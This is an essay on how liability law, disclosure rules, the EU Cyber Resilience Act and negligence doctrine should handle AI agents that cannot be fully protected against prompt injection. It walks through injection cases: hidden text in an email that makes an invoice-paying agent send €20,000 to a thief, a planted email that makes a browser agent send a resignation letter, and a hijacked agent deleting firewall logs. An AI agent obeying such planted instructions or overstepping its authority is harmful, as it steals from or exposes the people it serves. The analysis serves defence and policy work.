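# How law, regulation and insurance should treat AI agents whose exposure to prompt injection cannot be eliminated

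## What prompt injection is and why the law has to deal with it unfixed

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text. The attacker writes text that the model will read, worded to make the model do what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked for. The term dates from 2022. If a chatbot can only reply with text, an attack can at worst produce a bad answer. Attacks could do more harm once companies began to connect models to tools that let them send messages, buy goods, delete files or run code. A model connected to such tools is called an AI agent.

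Prompt injection attacks on agents are usually indirect. The attacker puts hostile text in a web page, an email or a shared file, which the agent then opens in the course of ordinary work. OpenAI's public explainer, *Understanding prompt injections*, likens this to phishing, because a third party misleads the model by slipping instructions into what it reads.

No known defence stops every such attack. Developers have made successful attacks much rarer, and businesses are already buying agents. Legislators, courts and insurers therefore have to decide on what terms companies may sell and use a product with a known weakness that nobody can yet remove.

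### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture maker with a dozen employees subscribes to an office assistant agent that reads its incoming email and can pay invoices from its bank account. Each morning the bookkeeper tells the agent to go through the new messages and pay whatever is due. For months this works well.

An attacker finds out who supplies the firm's timber and sends an email that looks like a routine message about an unpaid invoice. Part of the email is meant for the agent. The bookkeeper may never see this part, because it can be written in the same colour as the background, which hides it from people but not from software. The hidden text gives a new bank account for the supplier and makes it look as if the firm has already approved the change.

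The next morning the bookkeeper gives the usual instruction. The software around the model combines the seller's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the contents of the new emails, including the hostile one, into one long text called a prompt. The model processes all of it and produces the next step, also as text. If the attack works, that step is an order to pay €20,000 into the new account. Ordinary software sends the order to the bank with the firm's credentials, and to the bank it looks like a valid payment from a regular customer. The firm learns of the theft some weeks later, when the real supplier sends a reminder.

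Nobody broke into anything. The attacker needed only an email address, and criminals have long played the same trick on human bookkeepers.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. OpenAI had trained a second model to find weaknesses in the agent, and in one demonstration that model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user then asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its text as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

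*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a scenario closer to the furniture maker's. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with government cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The agent does all this under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. Anyone who later has to prove in court what went wrong will start from those logs.

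### Why databases have a complete fix and language models do not

In the 1990s, programmers met a problem that looks much like prompt injection, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's site lets staff look up an order by typing a surname. A careless program pastes the surname into the middle of an SQL command and sends the result to the database, which interprets all of it as SQL. An attacker who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can therefore add a command of their own, and may obtain every record in the shop's database.

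Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database engine a command with a placeholder for the surname, and the engine settles the command's structure before it handles the surname. It then treats the surname only as a value to compare with the names on file. If an attacker types SQL into the box, the engine searches for a customer with that text as a surname. No input can change this, because the input plays no part in deciding what counts as a command.

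A language model has no equivalent step. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model draws no internal distinction between data and instructions; there is only ever the "next token". A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes the sequence of tokens so far, calculates which ones are likely to follow, adds one, and repeats. The bookkeeper's request and the attacker's passage both enter this calculation as tokens, and the model writes the order to the bank token by token as well.

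Developers try to add a boundary between instructions and data. They train models to give instructions priority over text in the data that resembles an instruction, mark where outside text begins and ends, and run detectors that look for attacks. These measures help, but the markers are part of the text the model processes, and training makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out. David C considers filters that block known phrases the weakest measure, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly. David C's post also advises against buying any product whose maker promises to "stop" prompt injection.

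This difference matters in law. A court hearing a SQL injection case can ask whether the defendant used parameterised queries, and the answer does much to settle whether the defendant was careless. There is no such test for prompt injection, because a developer can apply every known defence and still sell an agent that one day pays the wrong party.

### The confused deputy

The furniture maker's agent is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that someone can induce to use, on their behalf, powers they lack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write anywhere on a company's machines. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the employee could not have done directly.

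In ordinary software, an engineer can fix this by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting and use only that party's rights. David C argues that a language model is different because it is "inherently confusable". To apply the check, the system would have to identify whose words prompted a given action, but the model processes the bookkeeper's words and the attacker's in the same calculation and cannot reliably report which of them produced the result.

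The post therefore concludes that designers should assume a successful injection is as bad as handing the attacker the agent's tools. The furniture maker would have to assume that anyone can use its agent's payment function, because anyone can send it an email. Designers should put their main effort into limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Where the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong technology.

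An obvious reply is that human employees can be confused too, and OpenAI has adopted this as a design principle. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit, and compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker acts for an employer but listens to outsiders all day, some of whom lie. A sensible employer expects a few of the lies to succeed and caps the refunds any one worker can give.

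Comparing a deceived agent to a swindled bookkeeper suits the sellers of agents, since nobody expects a firm to hire only people who cannot be fooled. But the comparison understates how far one deception can spread. An email that deceives one copy of an agent may deceive the same agent at every other firm that uses it, whereas a swindler has to work on bookkeepers one at a time because their habits and suspicions differ.

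### No full fix in sight

Two weeks after the NCSC's post, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about its own browser. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web. It added that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult, meaning guarantees that hold whatever the attacker writes. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) collected reactions from outside experts, who mostly agreed with OpenAI's diagnosis but doubted its remedy. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought automated attack-hunting would catch obvious failures without changing the underlying dynamic.

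OpenAI's admission deserves some weight because the company sells agents and the admission damages its own product. But OpenAI also had something to gain, since it could later argue that customers were not entitled to expect a fix for a weakness it had publicly called unfixable.

Neither statement is a proof. David C writes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigated SQL injection. The post is the signed opinion of a senior official, which carries less weight than formal guidance. Models have also changed a great deal in the year since, so either body may have revised its view.

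The NCSC has not, as far as its later publications show. The May 2026 guidance it co-wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate says that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks, and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the furniture maker should never have connected its agent to the bank account. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published interim advice, with formal guidance still to come. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model, because attackers can bypass them.

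OpenAI's tone has become more confident. In March 2026 the company said it expected a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human, though it conceded that this would not always be feasible or worth the cost. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported large gains from training models against an automated attacker. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) put resistance to indirect injection in the company's own tests at 99.79 per cent, up from 96.23. But OpenAI has not withdrawn its statement of December 2025, and a product that fails about once in five hundred attempts under test conditions still has the weakness. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit body that catalogues software vulnerabilities, told a London security conference in mid-2026 that the problem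 remained "unresolved".

Lawmakers should therefore assume that the risk is shrinking but will not reach zero on any timetable they can plan around.

### Who is involved, and what they stand to lose

The furniture maker's case involves five parties. The attacker wrote the email. The developer trained the model and, in this example, also sells the agent built on it. The deployer is the business that put the agent to work, here the furniture maker, and the user is the bookkeeper who gave the instruction. The timber supplier is an outsider that never agreed to deal with an AI agent and is waiting for its money. One party can hold two roles, so someone who runs an agent on their personal inbox is both deployer and user. There can also be more than five parties. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts the makers of tools and connecting software as a separate group with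 duties of its own.

The attacker should in principle pay for everything, but is often anonymous, abroad or penniless, so the dispute is about how to divide the loss among the other four parties. Evidence can be scarce. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to establish which component or design choice caused the error.

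Prompt injection can do more than steal money. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to extract private information from a conversation and send it to a third party. For the furniture maker, that information might be customers' addresses or an employee's salary. An agent with permission to edit files can also destroy them, as in the case of the firewall logs. Physical damage is the least documented harm, but the five governments' agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where a wrong command could stop a pump or open a valve.

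Almost all legal systems give the fullest protection against injury to people and damage to property. The furniture maker's €20,000 is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from any injury or physical damage. This is the most obvious harm an office agent can do, but in many countries the law makes such losses much harder to recover from anyone with whom the victim has no contract.

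### Four terms

Negligence is the breach of a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If the furniture maker sued the developer in negligence, the court would judge the developer's conduct, including how it tested the agent, what it told customers and whether it built in a limit on payments to new accounts. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would win, even though the furniture maker had lost its money.

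Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm that its product or activity caused, however careful it was. For products, however, the claimant normally has to show a defect, which is a lack of the safety that the law entitles people to expect. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends this regime to software, including AI, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive is awkward to apply to prompt injection, because a vulnerable agent would be defective only if people were entitled to expect a degree of safety that no manufacturer can fully deliver.

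Residual risk is the risk that remains after all available protective measures have been taken. The term comes from risk management, and David C explicitly applies it to prompt injection, arguing that no product or appliance will remove the danger and that the people who own the risk have to manage it through design and operation. The practical difference between negligence and strict liability is that negligence leaves the residual risk with the victim, while strict liability can move it to the maker.

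### Ban, permit, or permit on conditions

A legislature could ban agents that both read text from strangers and act on it. That would end the problem but also remove most of the agents' usefulness, since an office assistant, for example, needs to read incoming mail. Narrower prohibitions have serious support. If the agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks were binding, it would rule out the furniture maker's arrangement. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, still advises against systems in which an attack could do irreversible damage, even though he has reported a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of an email agent.

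A legislature could also permit agents on the same terms as any other software and leave losses to existing contracts and courts. Something like this happened with SQL injection. Databases spread across the web while few sites were protected, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches passed before better defaults made them rare. David C fears the same will happen with prompt injection, which has no equivalent of the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection.

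Most of the debate is about the remaining option, permitting agents on conditions, and there are five main views on what the conditions should be. One is that sellers should disclose the risk and let users decide whether to take it. OpenAI already does a version of this. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced warning labels for features whose risks the industry has not "yet fully addressed", because some users may be comfortable with those risks. Supporters of a duty of care would hold developers and deployers liable only for unreasonable carelessness. Supporters of strict product liability would make the maker pay for harm done by a defective agent, however careful the maker was. Others care less about who pays afterwards and want regulators to limit what an agent is able to do, for example by banning payments to a new account until a person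 has confirmed it. The insurance view is that successful attacks are a cost of doing business, and that the risk should be priced and pooled like that of fire or theft.

A country could adopt several of these together, and disclosure combines easily with any of the others. The main disagreements are about how long the weakness will last, whether limits on permissions work in practice and what drawbacks they have, and which of the four remaining parties can best bear a loss that none of them intended.

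## The case for disclosing the risk and letting users decide

Supporters of disclosure can start from OpenAI's comparison between scams and prompt injection in its own browser. People lose money to fraudulent emails every day, but nobody proposes withdrawing email. Users learn roughly what a scam looks like, keep large sums out of easy reach, and accept some losses because they want to hear from strangers. People who let an agent read their incoming mail face a similar tradeoff between risk and usefulness.

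Users also differ in how much a hijacked agent could harm them. A student who asks an agent to compare laptop prices, without logging in to anything, has little at stake if a web page hijacks it. A law firm that connects the same agent to its client files has much more at stake. A single legal standard would be needlessly strict for the student or too lax for the firm. OpenAI addresses this difference with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that switches off live web browsing, agent mode and file downloads, among other features. The company says most users do not need it, but that some will want to give up some usefulness for more safety.

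A fixed rule could also stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. Anthropic sells a browser extension, Claude in Chrome, that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives results from a test built on professional testers' attacks. With the best safeguards of November 2025, 16.7 per cent of attacks succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.5 model. By August 2026, with current safeguards, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Over the same period Anthropic stopped requiring the user to approve every action. By default, a second program now checks each action against the user's request and lets the safe ones through. A law passed in 2025 might have made user approval of every action compulsory, whereas a duty to disclose would only have required Anthropic to publish new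 figures.

When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that attackers would try to trick agents "in ways we can't predict", and that it was important to start learning from real use. The Decoder pointed out that users would bear the losses while OpenAI learned.

Finally, disclosure could make sellers compete on safety. If they all publish an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants, buyers can choose the safer product. Anthropic says it publishes its rates partly to help customers "make informed deployment decisions".

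### What three sellers tell their users

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the help page for the browser extension, tells users that the risk of prompt injection "is not zero" and that a successful attack could expose their data. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and messages.

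A bookkeeper who read that help page would keep the agent away from the firm's bank account. The launch announcement might leave a different impression, because in it Anthropic recommends using the extension on internal dashboards and vendor portals with the customer's existing logins. Many such portals hold the kind of company data that the help page warns about.

Google's equivalent is auto browse, a feature that lets its Gemini model carry out tasks in the Chrome browser. In *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google explains prompt injection with examples, such as a hidden instruction to post the user's private information on a public website. It calls the feature experimental and makes users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It also tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most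 important way to protect themselves. Yet nobody can monitor all of this activity, because subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can request up to 200 tasks a day, and some tasks can continue in a remote browser after the user has switched off the computer.

OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, are always on, each has its own computer, and users define what a dot may do on its own (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). OpenAI's *Service terms*, last updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for the actions dots take. Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, monitor their accounts and take any payment errors to their bank. The terms never mention prompt injection. Customers have to learn about it elsewhere, such as from OpenAI's public explainer, which acknowledges that its safety tips may not prevent every attack.

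None of these three sellers' passages on responsibility distinguishes between a purchase requested by the user and one requested by an attacker. If the furniture maker's agent had been sold on such terms, its seller would say that the firm was responsible for the €20,000 payment. The clauses may not settle the matter in court, because consumer law may override them and, in product liability law, a warning does not by itself cure a defect.

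Buyers also learn little from such terms about how dangerous a product is. Under a separate clause in OpenAI's terms, customers use connected apps at their own risk. *Apps Used At Own Risk*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, counts clauses of this type on 281 of the 343 platforms it follows, including Target's and Ford's. A customer who has accepted similar wording from a retailer has no reason to read it as a sign of unusual danger.

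### Comparing products by their attack rates

Published test results should be more informative than terms of use, because they differ from product to product. But when VentureBeat (2026) examined four developers' disclosures in June 2026, it found that no two could be compared.

| Developer and product | What it tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Four settings, including a browser, with attackers who adapted to the model | In the browser, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them |
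| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connections to other apps, with attacks already known | A robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No published injection test | A statement that resistance had improved |
| Meta, protective software for its Llama models | A public set of 97 agent tasks | Attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% |

Anthropic had set itself the hardest test and published the most, but a buyer who glanced at these figures might conclude that its model was the most dangerous of the four. Without a common test, disclosure can therefore put candid sellers at a disadvantage, and a seller that expects customers to misread its figures has a reason to publish fewer of them.

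Even the figures for one model vary widely. Anthropic's help page gives a success rate below 0.08 per cent for attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, in an internal test that combines known techniques, while the table gives 0.5 per cent with safeguards on. A firm that buys another company's Claude-based agent may get neither level of protection, because Anthropic supplies the model to outside developers without the safeguards it adds to its own products.

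The success rate of attacks depends on the attacker's skill as well as the product. In OpenAI's tests on the older GPT-5.1, its automated attacker found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios and human testers in 13 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) cautions that such percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability that a customer will suffer a breach. The furniture maker would want to know that probability, which also depends on how many attackers write to it and what its agent can do.

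Regulators could prescribe a common test, as they do for the fuel consumption of cars, but they would have to keep changing it. Anthropic retired its first browser test once no attack in it succeeded against its newest models, and OpenAI has dropped the app-connection test behind the 0.963 score because recent models do too well on it. The attacks in an official test would need to be new each year and at least partly secret, or developers would train their models to pass it.

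### Vulnerability disclosure without a patch

Software companies have a standard routine for disclosing security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately and agrees to keep it secret, often for 90 days, while the company prepares a patch. They then publish an advisory that names the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. Keeping the flaw secret protects users until a patch exists, and the advisory then prompts them to install it.

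The routine still works for many flaws in AI products. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a fault in ChatGPT's preview of web code that crafted content could use to bypass Lockdown Mode and extract a user's chats. The fault was in one identifiable feature, and a patch fixed it.

No patch eliminates prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, a technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1. TechRepublic reports that the rate was below 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had trained later models to resist such attacks. An advisory that labelled the flaw simply "fixed" or "unfixed" would mislead users, because the risk is much lower but still present.

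Researchers who keep a vulnerability secret until it is completely repaired may also wait for ever, but if they publish earlier, they give attackers a working method while users have no patch to install. The security firm PromptArmor faced this choice with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers had found a weakness in Anthropic's coding agent in October 2025 and PromptArmor found the same weakness in Cowork the following January. By PromptArmor's account, Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it. Anthropic told users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. PromptArmor went public so that users would at least know about the risk.

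Publishing an attack technique can still help users, because they can change what they let the agent do. An advisory written for this purpose would give the technique's success rate before and after the latest training, and name the permissions that make a successful attack harmful. OpenAI's account of the forged resignation letter described the attack, and the company had already released a model trained against similar attacks, but it did not say how often they still worked.

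### The 24-hour reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for software and hardware products, makes one form of disclosure compulsory. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, while most of its requirements, including the rules on design, apply from December 2027.

Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the act's reporting deadlines. A manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident response team. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available.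 That wording seems broad enough to cover a retrained model that only makes attacks rarer. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Fines for breaching the act can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Whether the theft from the furniture maker would trigger this duty depends first on how the firm uses its agent. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the European Commission's guidance of July 2026 treats an installed app or browser extension as a product under the act, but generally excludes a service that people reach only through a web browser. Claude in Chrome is an extension, so it appears to be covered. The model on Anthropic's servers probably is too, because the act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to work. An office assistant that runs entirely on a website would probably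 not be covered, although the same hostile email could deceive it.

The act also requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. This would cover an email sent by a thief but not OpenAI's demonstration with the resignation letter.

The 24-hour reporting period starts only when the agent's manufacturer, after an initial assessment, is reasonably certain that exploitation has occurred. The furniture maker learns of its loss weeks later, and the CRA does not require customers to tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer's own records may show only a valid payment order, so for many thefts the period might never start.

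The hardest question is what counts as one vulnerability. The act's definition covers any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit. If a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions is a single vulnerability, any developer that had seen real attacks before 11 September 2026 already knew it was being actively exploited. The Commission's guidance excuses manufacturers from reporting exploitation they knew of by then, so such a developer would never have to report a prompt injection as an exploited vulnerability. If every wording that works is instead a separate vulnerability, manufacturers could have to report each email that carries out a successful injection, and the authorities would receive more reports than they could handle.

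A sensible reading between these two would require manufacturers to report any new technique that works repeatedly against a particular product. Neither law firm mentions guidance on the point, so manufacturers may have to choose a reading until a regulator or a court does. The act's second trigger, a severe incident, may be more useful. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions. An agent that sends its owner's money to a thief arguably qualifies, however one counts vulnerabilities.

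The rules for bought-in components raise the same difficulty. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model must report a weakness in that model if attackers have exploited it in the company's own product. It must normally alert the model's developer too, unless it can confirm that the developer already knows. Developers have publicly acknowledged prompt injection for years. If prompt injection in general counts as the vulnerability, they always know already, and companies don't have to tell them about new attacks.

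Even a generous reading would do little for people choosing a product, because the manufacturer has to report to the authorities and inform its existing users but does not have to inform people who are still deciding whether to buy.

### Whether people heed warnings

Warnings protect only those who notice them, and hardly anyone reads contract terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. If buyers of AI agents behave the same way, very few know what they have accepted responsibility for.

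Warnings that interrupt people work much better. For *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent imitation phishing emails to sixty participants in a laboratory study, and 97 per cent fell for at least one. The participants' browsers then showed different kinds of warning. When the browser blocked the page and required a choice, 79 per cent of participants heeded the warning. Only one participant heeded a passive warning, which did not block the page.

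Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) found a similar effect in everyday use, based on records of more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2 per cent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites. These studies predate AI agents, and browser makers have since redesigned their warnings, but the findings still give good reason to think that a warning's form and timing matter a great deal.

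On that evidence, a help page or a clause in the terms will change little. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label should do somewhat better, because the company's coding agent shows it on the screen where developers turn on internet access. But a developer may see the label months before the agent opens a hostile page.

A warning at the moment of attack would be better still, and Claude in Chrome can already pause for the user's approval when its screening software flags a risk. But it can do so only if the software has recognised something suspicious. Browsers could warn about phishing sites because they had lists of known ones. An agent's user most needs a warning about the attack that the software has missed, when the only defence left is the user's own vigilance. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users not to expect to check every command and to watch for unexpected patterns instead.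 It also makes them responsible for scheduled tasks, which run while nobody is watching.

### People who never saw the warning

The comparison with scams is weakest for third parties. A person who falls for a scam has usually read the message and had some chance to doubt it. The timber supplier waiting for its €20,000 had no such chance, and neither would customers whose addresses a hijacked agent sent to a stranger. These third parties did not choose the agent, see a warning or accept any terms. Anthropic advises against using Claude in Chrome on sites that contain other people's personal information, but it gives this advice to the user, who has less to lose than the people whose information could be exposed.

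Defenders of disclosure can reply that most outsiders deal with a business, which can read a warning and act on it for all of them. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, for example, turns the seller's cautions into rules for the American university's staff and students, including manual approval for any task that involves sensitive accounts. Analysts at the research firm Gartner have gone further and warned companies to ban AI browsers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. Sellers also give business customers controls that individuals lack. An administrator can limit Claude in Chrome to a list of approved sites, and for organisations that handle American health records, Anthropic leaves the extension off until someone in charge turns it on.

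This reply is strong for a university or a hospital with a security team. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of information security, assumes that the reader's organisation formally reviews each proposed use of an agent. The furniture maker has a dozen employees and no head of information security, and its bookkeeper is about as likely as any other consumer to study a help page.

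Even a business that understands the warning may accept the risk, because the agent saves it money and part of any loss would fall on others, such as its suppliers and customers. It has a financial reason to protect them only if some other rule makes it liable for their losses.

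## The case for a duty of reasonable care

Negligence law can make a business liable for losses that its carelessness causes to its suppliers and customers. It would require developers and deployers of AI agents to make prompt injection attacks less likely to succeed and less damaging when they do, but not to make the agents invulnerable. A developer that skipped a cheap precaution could not defend itself by saying that the model would have stayed vulnerable anyway.

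Courts already apply a duty of reasonable care to other dangers that cannot be eliminated. No driver can rule out an accident, but a driver who speeds still has to compensate the people they injure.

A duty of reasonable care needs no new legislation, because tort law, the law of civil wrongs, covers a new technology from the day it appears. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

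### What the furniture maker would have to prove

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies these four elements to AI. The claimant has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true.

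Suppose the furniture maker sues the developer that sold it the agent. Modern courts usually accept that everyone has a duty not to create unreasonable risks for others, so duty is seldom in dispute when a product injures someone. Establishing a duty is much harder when the claimant has only lost money.

To decide whether the developer breached its duty, the court would ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Choi explains that ignorance of a common technique is no excuse, but that developers don't have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. The developer therefore need not have used a new experimental defence, though it would find it harder to justify an agent that could pay any sum to any account in response to an email.

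Causation is easier to prove when the missing precaution is a check on payments than when it is better training of the model. If ordinary software had held every payment to a new account until the bookkeeper confirmed it, the €20,000 would probably still be in the bank. But suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of attacks succeed against the agent as sold, and that training the developer carelessly omitted would have cut this to 6 per cent. The training would have stopped only four of every ten successful attacks. The furniture maker cannot show that the training would more likely than not have stopped the attack it suffered, so under the ordinary rule it loses, even though the developer was careless. Under that rule, a court can treat a missing defence as the cause of a particular theft only if the defence would have more than halved the success rate.

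The developer would also reply that the firm was careless to let an agent that reads strangers' emails pay its invoices, and many courts would reduce the firm's damages accordingly.

### How much care is enough

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a company had been careless to leave a barge in New York harbour with nobody on board. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Under this test, which lawyers call the Hand formula, it is careless to leave out a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected loss it prevents.

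In an invented example, an agent can pay from an account holding €500,000, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that an attacker uses it to empty the account. The expected loss is €50,000 a year. A limit on what the agent can pay without a person's approval would cost €20,000 a year in staff time and late payments. The model would be just as easy to deceive, so the chance of a successful attack would still be 10 per cent, but a thief could take at most €20,000. The expected loss would fall to €2,000 a year. Because the limit reduces the expected loss by €48,000 a year and costs €20,000, a firm that leaves it out is careless.

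Nobody knows the yearly chance of an attack, but a court may not need a precise figure. In this example, the limit is worth its cost whenever the chance is above about 4 per cent.

The same arithmetic shows when a firm can stop adding precautions. Suppose a detector costing €5,000 a year would halve the chance of a successful attack. Without the payment limit, it would save €25,000 a year on average, and the firm ought to buy it. With the limit, it would save only €1,000, and the firm could reasonably do without it. The remaining risk is a 10 per cent chance of losing €20,000, the sum the furniture maker lost. A firm with this limit could therefore suffer the same theft without anyone but the thief being at fault, and it would then have no negligence claim against anyone else.

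The Hand formula includes losses to other people, which a firm might otherwise ignore. Suppose €400,000 of the money in the account belongs to customers. The firm's own expected loss is then only €10,000 a year, so it would save money by not spending €20,000 on the limit. If it is also liable for its customers' losses, the limit becomes the cheaper choice.

### Answering for a thief's crime

A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, and defendants in prompt injection cases will argue that the attacker alone caused the loss. Choi notes that, as a rule, nobody owes a duty to stop third parties from doing harm. One exception covers defendants who made the danger worse.

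The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered this in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Hackers had stolen personal data about the employees of UPMC, a health care company, and the employees sued it. The trial court dismissed their negligence claim. The judge thought such claims could overwhelm the courts and drive employers out of business, and noted that UPMC was itself a victim (Locke Lord, *Dittman v. UPMC*, 2019). The supreme court disagreed. It held that UPMC had created a risk by collecting the data and storing it on systems connected to the internet, and that cybercrime was within the scope of that risk (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Recognizes Common Law Duty to Safeguard Personal Data*, 2018).

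Cetient's *Dittman, B. v. UPMC* quotes an earlier case for the general rule that careless defendants remain liable despite a later crime if they realised, or should have realised, that they were likely to create an opportunity for it. A firm that lets an agent read both its payroll and emails from strangers has arguably created such an opportunity.

*Dittman* has limits as a precedent. The court ruled at an early stage and had to assume that the employees' allegations were true (Hunton Privacy Blog, *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Ruling on Common Law Duty*, 2018), so it never decided whether UPMC had been careless. The case also concerned the company that held the data, so it supports claims against deployers more strongly than it supports claims against developers.

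In a prompt injection attack, a criminal turns the agent against the customer who bought it, and customers have a stronger claim to the developer's protection than strangers do. Against a duty of care, developers can cite decisions that protect ordinary commerce, such as rulings that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan favours similar restraint for some misuse of AI, such as a criminal's use of an efficient emailing tool to spread malware. In that example, however, the developer's customer is the criminal rather than the victim.

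Defendants may also argue that they could not have foreseen the particular attack. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers to call a harm unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. Abungu wants courts to ask instead whether the general category of harm was foreseeable, and to treat physical injury through malfunction or misuse as a foreseeable result of deploying autonomous agents. Abungu argues that developers choose to build opaque and unpredictable systems for their better performance, and should not escape liability because of that choice. Under Abungu's proposal, courts would apply this broad test when deciding whether a duty exists, and would decide breach and causation on the detailed facts to limit liability.

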